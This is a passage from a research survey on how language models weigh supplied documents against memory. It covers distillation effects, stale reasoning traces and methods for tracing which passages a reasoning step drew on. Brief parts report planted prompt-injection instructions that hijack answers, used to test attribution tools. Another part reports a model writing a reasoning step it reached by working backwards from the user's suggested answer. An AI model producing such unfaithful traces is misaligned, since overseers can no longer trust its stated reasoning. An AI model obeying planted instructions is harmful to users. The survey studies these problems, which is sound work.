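| Strongest quarter | 29% | 49% | 35% |

Distillation added 5 points where the student had little prior preference and 20 where that preference was strongest. We would expect this pattern if training had made the student rely more on memory to reach its answer. Xu and colleagues call the pattern only an association, because they did not examine the model's internals.

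A short proof in the paper generalizes the argument about the tower and partly explains how a teacher with the document in its input could teach a student to rely on the document less. If every question in the training data comes with just one document, then for any model that reads the documents, there is a possible model that reads only the questions and produces exactly the same outputs on those data, so both get the same training score.

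A toy model from the same paper shows where the trouble comes from. Let *u* be how strongly the question alone favours the original answer, and *v* how strongly a document favours the answer it supports. The log-odds of the original answer (which rise with its probability) are then:

With the original document: u + v

With the edited document: u − v

Training on original documents rewards a higher *u* + *v*, whether the increase comes from *u* or *v*. If it comes from *u*, the student does better on the original document but is less likely to change its answer when the document changes. A real network is far more complicated, but this arithmetic shows how accuracy on original documents can rise while accuracy on changed documents falls.

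### Two documents for one question

The student improved most when the researchers marked the decisive passage for the teacher but not for the student. It reached 60.6% original accuracy and 52.6% counterfactual accuracy, and bypass fell to 14.8%. When the teacher received only the identification numbers of the relevant paragraphs, the figures were 57.3%, 47.8% and 22.8%. So distillation doesn't have to weaken the use of evidence, and the teacher's uncertainty about where the evidence lies seems to be part of the problem. Even with the passage marked, original accuracy rose by 11.6 points over the untrained student, while counterfactual accuracy rose by only 8.1. The method also requires someone to find the decisive passage for every training question.

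Their own remedy needs no marking when the teacher is at work, though they do have to build and check the edited documents. Each training question comes with two documents, D⁰ and D¹, that support different answers, a⁰ and a¹. A model that looks only at the question gives the same answer both times, so it can be right for at most one of them. The student receives distillation on both, plus a penalty:

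L_pair = max(0, m − s(a⁰ | q, D⁰) + s(a¹ | q, D⁰)) + max(0, m − s(a¹ | q, D¹) + s(a⁰ | q, D¹))

s(a | q, D) is the student's average log-probability per token for answer *a* given question *q* and document *D*. The penalty is zero only when, given each document, that document's answer scores higher than the other answer by at least the margin *m*. In the toy model, training on such pairs pushes *u* towards zero.

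On QASPER, this recovered 3.5 of the 5.3 points (66%) of counterfactual accuracy that ordinary distillation had lost, and kept 2.9 of the 3.4 points gained on original documents. Across both datasets and two student sizes, it recovered 54% to 66% of the loss and kept 80% to 85% of the gain.

Paired training only partly repaired the student, which still did worse than the student with no training on all four measures of evidence use in the table. Training on edited documents without the penalty cut bypass to 27.2%, but counterfactual accuracy was 38.5%, slightly below ordinary distillation. That student had learned to drop the old answer but not to find the new one. All of these results come from students with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters, so they are reason for caution about the method but do not measure how any large model behaves.

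### A trace from an earlier version

The document can also change after the model has reasoned about it. An assistant might analyse a draft contract, receive the revised version, and answer with its old analysis still in the input. Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested this by making two versions of the evidence, having the model write a trace from each, and then combining every version with every trace. With the tower as an illustration, the four combinations are:

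| Document when the model answers | Trace written from the 1889 text | Trace written from the 1899 text |
|---|---|---|
| Says 1889 | Both support 11 | Document supports 11, trace supports 1 |
| Says 1899 | Document supports 1, trace supports 11 | Both support 1 |

They took multi-hop questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue and replaced the answer throughout the relevant paragraphs. They kept only the pairs where a verifying model got the intended answer from each version, which left 683 from HotpotQA and 417 from MuSiQue. For each model, they then kept only the pairs where each trace stated the answer from its own version and not the answer from the other.

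The models answered in two arrangements. In the first, called continuation, the program puts the question and current document in the prompt, inserts the stored trace into the model's thinking section, closes that section, and has the model answer immediately. In the second, a separate call, the program sends a new request with thinking turned off, containing the question, the trace as ordinary text, and the document, in that order.

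The table shows results when the model is given only the relevant paragraphs. "Value of the trace" is how many points of accuracy the model loses without the trace when the trace and document agree. "Follows the document" covers cases where they conflict.

| Model and dataset | Value of the trace: continuation | Value of the trace: separate call | Follows the document: continuation | Follows the document: separate call |
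|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 4.7 | 4.7 | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 5.2 | 8.3 | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 6.6 | 3.7 | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 14.4 | 19.0 | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 14.1 | 9.6 | 10.7% | 40.7% |

For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the share of HotpotQA answers that followed the out-of-date trace fell from 69.4% to 15.9% when the model answered in a separate call. But the trace improved the score by the same 4.7 points in both arrangements. A test that deletes the trace, like the truncation tests, would therefore have found no difference between them, because it measures how much the trace helps and not how closely the answer follows it.

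The separate call barely reduced accuracy when the trace was up to date. In those cases, gpt-oss-20b answered 96.2% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 96.7% in continuation.

### The last line and the irrelevant paragraphs

Most of a trace's benefit came from its final line. When the prompt contained the original questions and all the paragraphs, two Qwen3 models scored at most 2.0 points lower with only that line than with the whole trace. Removing the line and keeping the rest lowered their scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points. However, these traces were short (Qwen3-14B's averaged 68 tokens on the HotpotQA pairs), so the final line may matter less in the long traces that reasoning models write on hard problems.

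The final conclusion is the part that goes wrong when the document changes. In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph, while still giving the model the full evidence. Across four Qwen3 sizes, 40% to 64% of previously right answers became wrong, and the model gave the inserted title in 28% to 42% of cases.

Adding irrelevant paragraphs, or distractors, weakened the advantage of a separate call. On the MuSiQue conflicts, the rate at which gpt-oss-20b followed the document fell from 62.1% to 41.3%, and Qwen3-14B's rate fell from 40.7% to 25.3%. Gemma4-E4B lost only 0.3 points on HotpotQA, so the effect varies a lot between models.

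Removing distractors also helped more before the model wrote its trace than after. Qwen3-8B answered 35.0% of the MuSiQue questions correctly with distractors present throughout. Removing them after it reasoned but before it answered raised this to 39.5%, and removing them before it reasoned raised it to 47.0%.

### Asking for a check, or starting again

The researchers told Qwen3-14B to check each step of its old reasoning against the document and to follow the evidence if the two disagreed. This did not help on the HotpotQA conflicts in the continuation arrangement, where the model followed the old trace 73.6% of the time with the instruction and 72.2% without it.

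When the model reasoned afresh from the current document, with the old trace included as notes that might be outdated or wrong, it followed the document in 86.6% of conflicts. That is close to the 90.2% accuracy of its original reasoning on the same evidence. This took about twice as much generated text, 145 tokens per answer instead of 77.

The comparison puts checking at a slight disadvantage because, in continuation, the model had to answer immediately after the stored trace. It wrote only about nine new tokens on average, so it had no room to write out the check it was supposed to do. The experiment shows that an instruction to check is a poor safeguard on its own, but it doesn't test whether a model would correct its trace if it had space to go through the steps.

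Rewriting the trace also worked better than adding evidence when the first trace had come from irrelevant paragraphs alone. Among HotpotQA questions that gpt-oss-20b then got wrong both in continuation and in a separate call, supplying the right paragraphs beside the old trace corrected 4.1% of the answers in continuation and 32.4% in a separate call. Replacing the old trace with one written from the right paragraphs corrected about 50% in either arrangement.

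### The order of the inputs

The two arrangements differ in three ways, any of which could contribute to the jump from 24.0% to 78.0%. The trace moves out of the thinking section, the instruction changes, and the document moves from before the trace to after it. The jump therefore doesn't show on its own that a model relies more on its own thoughts than on the same words in a message. Li and colleagues reran the separate call with the document first and the trace last, as in continuation. These are the shares of HotpotQA conflicts in which the answer followed the document.

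| Model | Continuation | Separate call, trace last | Separate call, document last |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 70.8% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 37.8% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 28.8% | 60.1% |

For Gemma and Qwen, the order of the inputs accounts for 60% to 91% of the difference between the two arrangements across both datasets. These models seem largely to follow whichever source comes last. For gpt-oss-20b, order matters much less on HotpotQA, and most of the difference comes from the thinking section and the instruction. The experiment changed those two together, so their effects can't be separated.

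Labelling the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning made the models follow the document slightly more often, by 3.2 to 7.7 points. This result counts against the idea that models follow a trace because they recognise it as their own.

The results for each model include only pairs whose traces clearly stated their own answer, so they cover sharp disagreements but not vague or hesitant traces. The set of pairs also differs between models, which makes comparisons between arrangements more reliable than comparisons between models.

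### Where memory comes in

The crossed design also gives some evidence of memory's influence, because the original answer is true and the edited one usually is not. Memory should make the model more likely to follow the document when the document is original and the trace comes from the edited version, and more likely to follow the trace in the reverse case. These are the shares of HotpotQA answers that followed the document.

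| Model and arrangement | Original document, trace from edited version | Edited document, trace from original version |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, continuation | 31.7% | 16.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, separate call | 84.4% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, continuation | 18.5% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-14B, separate call | 72.7% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, separate call | 77.9% | 38.9% |

The answer followed the document more often when the model's memory was likely to support it. Even so, when the model continued from the old trace, the answer usually followed the trace in both directions, even when memory was likely to support the document.

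Memory may not explain the whole difference between the columns. The edits changed the answer wherever it appeared, but an unedited fact nearby can still imply the original answer, which would make the edited document less convincing. The researchers also didn't establish that each model knew each answer. With neither a document nor a trace, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 31.0% of a larger set of HotpotQA questions exactly right, so it probably didn't remember many of the answers, though it may still have found some of them familiar when it read them in a trace. Its figures in the columns come from only 149 pairs.

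DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much larger than the other models, but overall it followed the document in 58.4% of conflicts, less often than gpt-oss-20b in a separate call. Within the Qwen3 family, size helped somewhat in continuation. On the HotpotQA pairs that all four sizes kept, evidence-following rose from 8.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 21.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Tests on larger commercial models

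Neither Xu and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested an Anthropic or Google Gemini model, and the only OpenAI model they tested was gpt-oss-20b. Jeripity Venkata tested leading commercial models, but with simpler conflicts. He took 450 factual questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and added one confidently worded false sentence to each, such as one naming the wrong director. The table shows the share of answers that followed the false sentence. The last two columns cover only 100 of the questions.

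| Model | False sentence alone | After the model had already answered | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

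With no document, these models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so they often had no correct memory to contradict the false sentence. But that can't explain the first column, because Claude and GPT-5.5 still accepted the false sentence 98.7% of the time on the one-third of questions about the best-known subjects.

For the second column, the model first answered from memory, and the user then said that a new source disagreed. The earlier answer is somewhat like an old trace, because it puts the model's previous conclusion in its input. It mattered most for well-known facts, where Claude followed the false sentence 71.7% of the time, compared with 95.3% for obscure ones. DeepSeek V3's figure in this column is low partly because it often hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time.

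The models answered these questions without writing a reasoning trace, and a one-line document is easier to find and follow than a forty-page contract. Several of these companies have also released newer versions since. So there is good evidence that a large commercial model will adopt a fact from a short text, but little evidence about what it does when its own long analysis contradicts a revised document.

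In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) used longer texts and questions that require reasoning. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, wrote 12 questions for each, and made ten fictitious versions in which every name, date and number changed but the logic stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 95.67% of the questions correctly with the real articles and 92.30% with the fictitious ones. On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced details, all nine models did significantly worse with the fictitious text, by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

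When they failed, however, they almost never gave the answer from the real article. That happened in 1.0% to 3.2% of the failures on reasoning questions. This looks like a contradiction of the high bypass rates that Xu and colleagues found, but the tests differ in a way that probably explains it. Xu and colleagues changed one fact in a paper and kept the question, so the question could still prompt the remembered answer. In a completely fictitious article, the question is about an invented person or company, and there is little to prompt the memory. (The denominators differ too: bypass is a share of originally right answers, and the other figure is a share of wrong ones.)

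Another experiment supports this explanation. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced only some of the names and numbers, accuracy fell until about half were fictitious, then partly recovered. A text that mixes familiar and altered facts, as most revised contracts and updated articles do, seems harder to read faithfully than one that is entirely new.

Models still scored higher on real articles than on fictitious ones when they reasoned in writing before answering. OLMo-3 7B Think, which reasons first, beat the version that does not by 15.0 points on real articles and 12.6 on fictitious ones, so it depended slightly more on familiar material. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium improved both scores, and raising it to high lowered them, but a gap of 3 to 4 points remained at every setting.

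### When the document is wrong

All of these tests give credit for following a text that the researchers had made false. That is sensible for measurement but would be dangerous as a rule for behaviour. A person who asks when the Eiffel Tower opened wants the answer 1889, even if the model retrieves a web page with the wrong date. Jeripity Venkata observes that a model that accepts what almost any document says is easy to correct but also easy to mislead. Xu and colleagues warn against treating compliance with counterfactual documents as a general measure of trustworthiness.

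A model can just as easily make the reverse mistake of trusting its memory over a correct document. Its memory stops at the end of its training, so a document that contradicts it may be newer. If a company changed its refund policy last week, the policy the model remembers is wrong, however often it appeared in the training data. The model can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the document contains an error or an update.

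The user's instruction can determine which source the answer follows in some cases. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, the instruction had the largest effect of anything he varied. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models, at least, followed the same false sentence every time under one instruction and 6% to 12% of the time under the other. He suggests telling models to check unverified sources against their own knowledge, but nobody has established that this would protect against someone deliberately planting false text.

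The error can also come from the user. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave models an accurate summary of a neighbourhood in Chicago, Paris or Hanoi and then made a claim that the summary refuted, so following the text meant contradicting the user. Whether a model resisted the false claim depended more on its family and generation than on its size.

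Search results often disagree without any of them being false. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) had people label the disagreements among the top ten Google results for a range of queries. Some pages were out of date, in which case a model should prefer the newer page. Some expressed conflicting opinions, and a model should report both views. Others gave complementary information that only looked contradictory, and a model should combine them. A score for following one given text can't measure whether a model does any of this.

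## Can one tell which passages a reasoning step was drawn from?

One can often tell which passages a reasoning step was drawn from, but only by experiment. Researchers remove or alter parts of the text and measure how much the step changes. These tests can miss a passage that mattered if another passage, an earlier step or the model's memory could supply the same fact. A citation in the reasoning trace is much easier to get, but it doesn't show that the model used the cited passage.

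### Supporting a step and causing it

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies passages that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies passages that caused the model to write it. Suppose a model misreads a clause in a contract and gives the wrong notice period. Because no passage in the contract supports that step, a corroborative method may find nothing, but a contributive method should find the misread clause.

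Even a correct reasoning step may cite a passage it wasn't drawn from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. A model that already knows the answer may write "Berlin" and then cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct, but the model didn't need the document. It might even cite a document about Berlin's nightlife simply because the word "Berlin" appears there.

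Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily such a citation can shift to another passage. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from five passages and cite one passage per sentence. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and ran the model again. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

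Citations moved to the altered passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 percentage points or more.

Khan and Bhuyan's test measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, so they go a bit too far when they describe the result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions. Whether a citation moves doesn't establish whether it originally named the passage the model used. But the test does show that a few shared words can be enough to attract a citation.

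Having a model pick out evidence before it answers can make its citations more accurate. In *CoTAR*, Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 first list the relevant extracts from each passage. Its average citation score rose from 77.8 to 81.9 when it cited extracts, but fell from 68.3 to 67.1 when it cited whole passages. These scores measure whether the citations match those in a reference answer and whether the cited text supports the claim, so a citation added after the answer was written could do well on both.

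### Removing one passage at a time

Leave-one-out attribution measures how much less likely a step becomes without a given passage. With *R* for the set of passages, *q* for the question and sᵢ for the step, the score of passage rⱼ is:

score(rⱼ, sᵢ) = log P(sᵢ | R, q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁) − log P(sᵢ | R without rⱼ, q, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)

The program gives the model the step it has already written, with and without the passage in the input, and records the step's probability each time. A large positive score means the step depended heavily on the passage, and a negative score means the passage made the step less likely.

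The table applies this to the first step of a trace about the Eiffel Tower. All the probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| What the text says | Step | What the program removes | Probability before → after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage says 1899 | Opened in 1899 | That passage | 0.80 → 0.002 | 5.99 |
| One passage says 1899 | Opened in 1899 | A passage about the paint | 0.80 → 0.78 | 0.03 |
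| Two passages say 1899 | Opened in 1899 | Either one of them | 0.80 → 0.76 | 0.05 |
| Two passages say 1899 | Opened in 1899 | Both of them | 0.80 → 0.002 | 5.99 |
| One passage says 1889 | Opened in 1889 | That passage | 0.95 → 0.85 | 0.11 |
| One passage says 1899 | Opened in 1889 | That passage | 0.15 → 0.85 | −1.73 |

The method works well in the first two rows, where it picks out the passage with the date and not the one about paint. In the last row, the negative score is good evidence that the model took 1889 from memory, since the passage made a different date more likely.

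The third row is the best-known failure. Either passage can replace the other, so both score near zero, although the step depends on having at least one of them. The fifth row fails for a similar reason: the passage gives the true date, which the model can recall from memory if the program removes the passage. The score is therefore low even if the model did read the date there. Leave-one-out measures whether the model needed a passage, which isn't quite the same as whether it used it.

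The method is also slow on long documents, because it takes one run of the model for each part removed. A contract of 800 sentences would need about 800 runs. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) estimate all the scores with a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required, not on the length of the text. Their guarantee holds only if the model meets a mathematical condition, roughly that the effects of removing several parts together are limited. They tested their method on a model with 1 billion parameters.

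### Sharing the credit

Real documents often repeat facts, and sometimes one of the copies is malicious. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One text announces the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output that same date. Removing either text barely changes the answer, so leave-one-out can overlook both.

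Shapley values address this by testing each passage in combination with every possible set of the others. If *k* is the number of passages and v(S) is the log-probability of the step when the model has only the passages in *S*, then:

φ(rⱼ) = Σ over S ⊆ R∖{rⱼ} of [ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! ] × [ v(S ∪ {rⱼ}) − v(S) ]

With just the two passages that say 1899, the formula averages two cases. Adding a passage raises the log-probability by 5.94 when the other is absent (from a probability of 0.002 to 0.76) and by 0.05 when the other is already there. The average is about 3.0, so both passages now get a high score.

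Twenty passages have more than a million possible combinations, so researchers use random samples of them. Wang, Zou and colleagues also save time by scoring groups of passages, discarding the lowest-scoring groups and splitting the rest until single passages remain.

ContextCite was an earlier attempt to reduce the computation needed. It removes random sets of sentences, records the probability of the response each time, and fits a linear formula with a weight for each sentence. In one example, it needed 32 runs for a text of 98 sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it on answers that a planted instruction had hijacked, it ranked the instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time.

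None of these methods can identify which of two identical passages the model used. The two passages get equal Shapley values because they have equal effects, even if the model copied the date from only one. This matters if one of them comes from a source that the user shouldn't trust, but for many purposes either passage would do as a citation.

### Tracing a later step

The second step in the tower trace is "1900 − 1899 = 1". By then, the date 1899 is in both the passage and the first step. If the program removes only one of them, the model can still take the date from the other. A trace creates this kind of duplicate whenever it quotes its document, and leave-one-out handles such duplicates badly.

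A method for tracing a reasoning step to its sources has to consider the earlier steps as well as the prompt. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this with AttriCoT, which removes each part of the prompt and each step in turn and measures the effect on every later step. Someone can use the resulting table of scores to trace the answer back to a step, and that step back to the prompt. An extended version also removes some pairs together, which should help when the same information appears twice, but it improved the results only slightly.

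To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-ranked parts and measured how far the probability of the later text fell. On GSM8K, with traces from an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, AttriCoT got 231 on this measure (higher is better). When asked to rank the parts by importance, the same model got at most 107, and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B got at most 136. The measure favours AttriCoT, which also ranks parts by removing them and measuring the fall in probability. Still, the gap suggests that asking a model which parts mattered is a poor substitute for measuring the effect of removing them.

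The prompt strongly influenced the first steps of the trace, then had less influence, and then more again in the middle or later part. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues suggest that the models return to the question to check an answer. Models might return to a document in the same way, but the experiments covered mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, with no long text to reread.

A model may behave oddly when a passage is removed, and altering the passage instead avoids this problem. In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) used 50 artificial logic problems with premises such as "Alex is a wumpus" and rules about what every wumpus is. Nakamura replaced one term with an invented word, reran GPT-4o and compared each step's conclusion with the original. In 30 cases, a step named a premise but its conclusion stayed the same when that premise changed.

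Some of the 30 apparent false citations may be real dependencies, because the test can't detect every dependency. If the program replaces "wumpus" everywhere, Alex still ends up in the same final category, so a step can depend on "Alex is a wumpus" without its conclusion changing. All 33 of the real dependencies that the test missed involved premises of this kind. Nakamura also reports "right answer, wrong reasoning" in 66% of the problems, but every one of those cases involves such a premise, so the figure is little evidence of bad reasoning.

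### Checking steps with logic

Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *NSF-CoT*, combine a test of use with a test of support. Their method has three stages:

1. It converts the facts in the supplied text, and each step of the trace, into simple logical statements. The first step about the tower might become opened(tower, 1899).
2. It uses counterfactual attribution, which asks how a step would change if the facts were different or absent, to estimate which facts the model relied on for each step.
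3. It checks each step with an SMT solver and a model judge. An SMT solver is software that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. If the facts and the opposite of a step can't all be true, the step follows from the facts.

The method then gives each step three scores and combines them into a single faithfulness score. Groundedness measures whether the full text supports the step, validity measures whether the facts the model relied on support it, and utility measures whether the step helps the model reach its final answer.

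The first two scores correspond to the two questions about a citation. Suppose the text correctly gives a date as 1889, but the model takes the date from memory. The step is grounded because the text contains the date, but it should fail on validity because the model did not rely on the text for it. The accuracy of the validity score depends on the attribution method. If that method removes one fact at a time and the text states the same fact twice, removing either copy may change nothing, so a well-supported step could appear to have no basis.

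Pramanik and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA and on two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and QASC. It consistently did better than causal mediation, perturbation probes and behavioural monitoring. It also found steps that made the model's final decision worse. But science facts such as those in OpenBookQA are short and simple, and a contract full of exceptions would be much harder to translate into logic.

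Translation into logical formulas can fail visibly or silently. *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) found two common errors in a small Qwen model's translations, both of which software can detect. In one, the formula contained a symbol that the software didn't expect. In the other, the same relation had different numbers of terms in different places, as if one formula contained opened(tower, 1899) and another contained opened(tower).

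A formula that is well formed but means the wrong thing is more dangerous. If the translator turns "almost all advances raise ethical dilemmas" into "all advances raise ethical dilemmas", the solver will approve a step that claims too much, because it reasons correctly from a sentence that differs from the one in the document.

*VeriCoT* (2025) accepts a chain of thought only if it can find premises in the context that together imply every step. A single step that it can't put into logic therefore prevents approval, even if the step is sound. The model judge in NSF-CoT may accept some of these steps, but its verdict is less certain than a proof.

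### Hiding the cited evidence

*DocTrace* (Xiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested citations in long documents with tables, charts and images. The system, built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, first picks out pages that seem relevant. It divides these into blocks, such as a paragraph or a table, and writes a graph of its reasoning. Each node either cites a block or contains a conclusion drawn from earlier nodes.

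The researchers took questions that the system had answered correctly and hid all the blocks that its graph cited. The answer changed in 264 of 319 cases (82.8%). As a control, they hid the same number of uncited blocks, and the answer changed in 30 of 313 cases (9.6%).

The comparison with the control is good evidence that the cited blocks, taken together, usually contained something the answer needed. It rules out the possibility that the 82.8% arose mainly because the model changed its answer whenever any part of a page was missing.

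The test is weaker evidence about the individual citations. The researchers hid all the cited blocks at once, so one essential block could account for the whole change. Most uncited blocks were probably irrelevant to the question, so a stricter comparison would hide uncited blocks on the same subject. A separate program that searched for the blocks containing the answer might also do well on this test, even though its citations would not show how the model had reasoned.

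The answer stayed the same in the other 55 cases. The model may have found the fact elsewhere on the page, remembered it or guessed. The test also leaves out wrong answers, where a reader would most want to know which passage the model misread. Xiang and colleagues note that the test measures how the model's behaviour depends on its input, and doesn't establish that the model internally follows its graph.

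They also report 99.5% "evidence grounding", but this measures only whether the cited block exists, not whether it supports the step. The pages cited in the graphs matched the pages that people had marked as evidence with an F1 score of 72.5%.

### Looking inside the network

Examining a model's internal workings might show which of two identical passages it drew on, which tests of its inputs and outputs can't do. Language models contain many attention heads, components that draw information from earlier tokens as the model writes each new one. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified a small set of heads that copy information from the input to the output. It found that these retrieval heads matter more than other heads for extracting answers from a text and for chain-of-thought reasoning.

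To find retrieval heads, researchers hide a sentence with the answer to a question in a long, irrelevant text and ask the model the question. A head's retrieval score is the fraction of the answer's tokens that the head copies while the model responds. If a retrieval head attends to one of the passages that contain "1899" as the model writes that date, that is some evidence that the date came from that passage.

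This works best for literal copying. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that help a model paraphrase a text or reason about it. A step that combines two clauses in new words may therefore be much harder to trace than a quotation.

Attention in general is also an inconsistent guide to influence. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues ranked sentences by the average attention each received across all heads, the rankings were almost as good as ContextCite's for Llama-3-8B but poor for Phi-3-mini.

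Circuit tracing goes further by mapping how features inside a network influence one another and the output. Anthropic used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model wrote out a calculation with an easy square root, its internal steps matched the steps it wrote. In another case, it had to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and the user said the answer should be 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, but tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 in the user's prompt. This is a real case like trace B in the tower example.

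These were individual cases, and Anthropic reported that its maps gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* uses similar maps on a larger scale, training a classifier to recognise wrong steps from the structure of the maps. The classifier helps to detect errors, but it doesn't identify a step's source, because a correct step can come from the document or from memory. The retrieval-head research is closer to the problem of reading documents, but its scores describe what a head generally does, so connecting a particular step to a particular passage would still require a separate analysis.

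## What keeps reasoning closer to the supplied text?

Programs that let a model reason only from sentences copied from the supplied text give the tightest control, but they work only if the text contains everything the answer needs. Training that rewards steps grounded in the text is more flexible. In several experiments with small models, it reduced ungrounded steps, and the answers also improved. Telling a model to quote or cite the text is the easiest method to use but gives the weakest control.

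### Asking for quotations and citations

Telling a model to cite its references doesn't reliably keep its reasoning grounded in them. Every ungrounded step in the benchmark by Pham and colleagues came from a model that had been given this instruction. The benchmark has no matching traces written without the instruction, so we can't tell from it how many errors the instruction prevented.

Having the model extract text first has had mixed results. GPT-4's citations improved when Berchansky and colleagues had it cite the extracts, but extracting first produced the least faithful summaries in Yuan and Zhang's human evaluation.

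Citing can also lower accuracy. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B answer multi-hop questions from passages that included distractors. Some prompts required the model to list the documents it would rely on before it reasoned, and others did not. The untrained model's accuracy was 1.9 to 5.6 percentage points lower with the list in all six comparisons, which covered three datasets, each with and without a written plan. This is likely because the model had to choose documents before working out which ones mattered.

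After the researchers trained the model, the list helped in five of the six comparisons. But the training also rewarded the model for listing the right documents, so the list itself may not explain all of the improvement.

### Reasoning from selected sentences only

In 2022, two projects at DeepMind replaced the instruction with a restriction. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, split each reasoning step into two calls to a language model:

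1. In the selection call, the model receives the text and the question, and chooses the facts for a single step.
2. In the inference call, the model receives only those facts, without the question or the earlier steps, and writes one new fact that follows from them.

The program adds the new fact fₜ to the text, so that Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ ∪ {fₜ}, and starts again. In one example, the selected facts are that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and the inference is that Emily is afraid of mice.

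When the model wrote out its selections freely, it often made up facts, so the program has the model score every sentence already in the text and takes the most probable one. A selection can then contain only sentences from the original text or from earlier inferences.

On ten logic tasks, this method nearly tripled a 7-billion-parameter model's score compared with answering directly, and nearly doubled it compared with chain-of-thought prompting. The small model often beat one with 280 billion parameters.

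Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, extended the idea and formally defined what it guarantees. Each step is a pair ⟨s, i⟩, where s is a set of selected statements and i is the inference. A trace is connected if every selected statement comes from the supplied text or an earlier inference. It is valid if it is connected and each i follows logically from its s. This is close to the definition of grounding in *GRACE*, except that here the program ensures the trace is connected. The logic of each inference still depends on the model, which can make mistakes even when the selected statements are good.

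In one system, a selection model writes only labels, such as "sent 3", and ordinary software replaces each label with the matching sentence. One test question was what would reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. According to the supplied text, runways are pathways for airplanes, airports have runways, and congestion usually falls as the number of pathways rises. The system combines the first two statements, adds the third, and concludes that more runways usually mean less congestion.

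A third model, the halter, checks after each step whether the latest inference is enough to answer the question. For the science questions, this check uses the question and the inference. A second prompt then gives the halter only the inference and the answer options, and it picks the closest match. For the logic problems, a single prompt contains both the inference and the question. If the system runs out of steps, it returns "Unknown". A fourth model rates partial traces, and a search keeps the best ones, much as in tree of thoughts.

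The system correctly answered 88.1% of a set of logic problems and 78.1% of a set of school science questions that came with relevant facts. When it gave an answer other than "Unknown", it was almost always right on the logic problems and right at least 83.7% of the time on the science questions.

This design also helps with process faithfulness. In Jia and colleagues' terms, it narrows the direct route from the prompt to the answer, because the halter receives only the question and the latest inference, not the supplied text. Some of that route stays open because the halter still receives the question. The selection model receives it too, so it could select sentences that lead to an answer it was already likely to give, just as the email in the bids example affected which merits the model listed.

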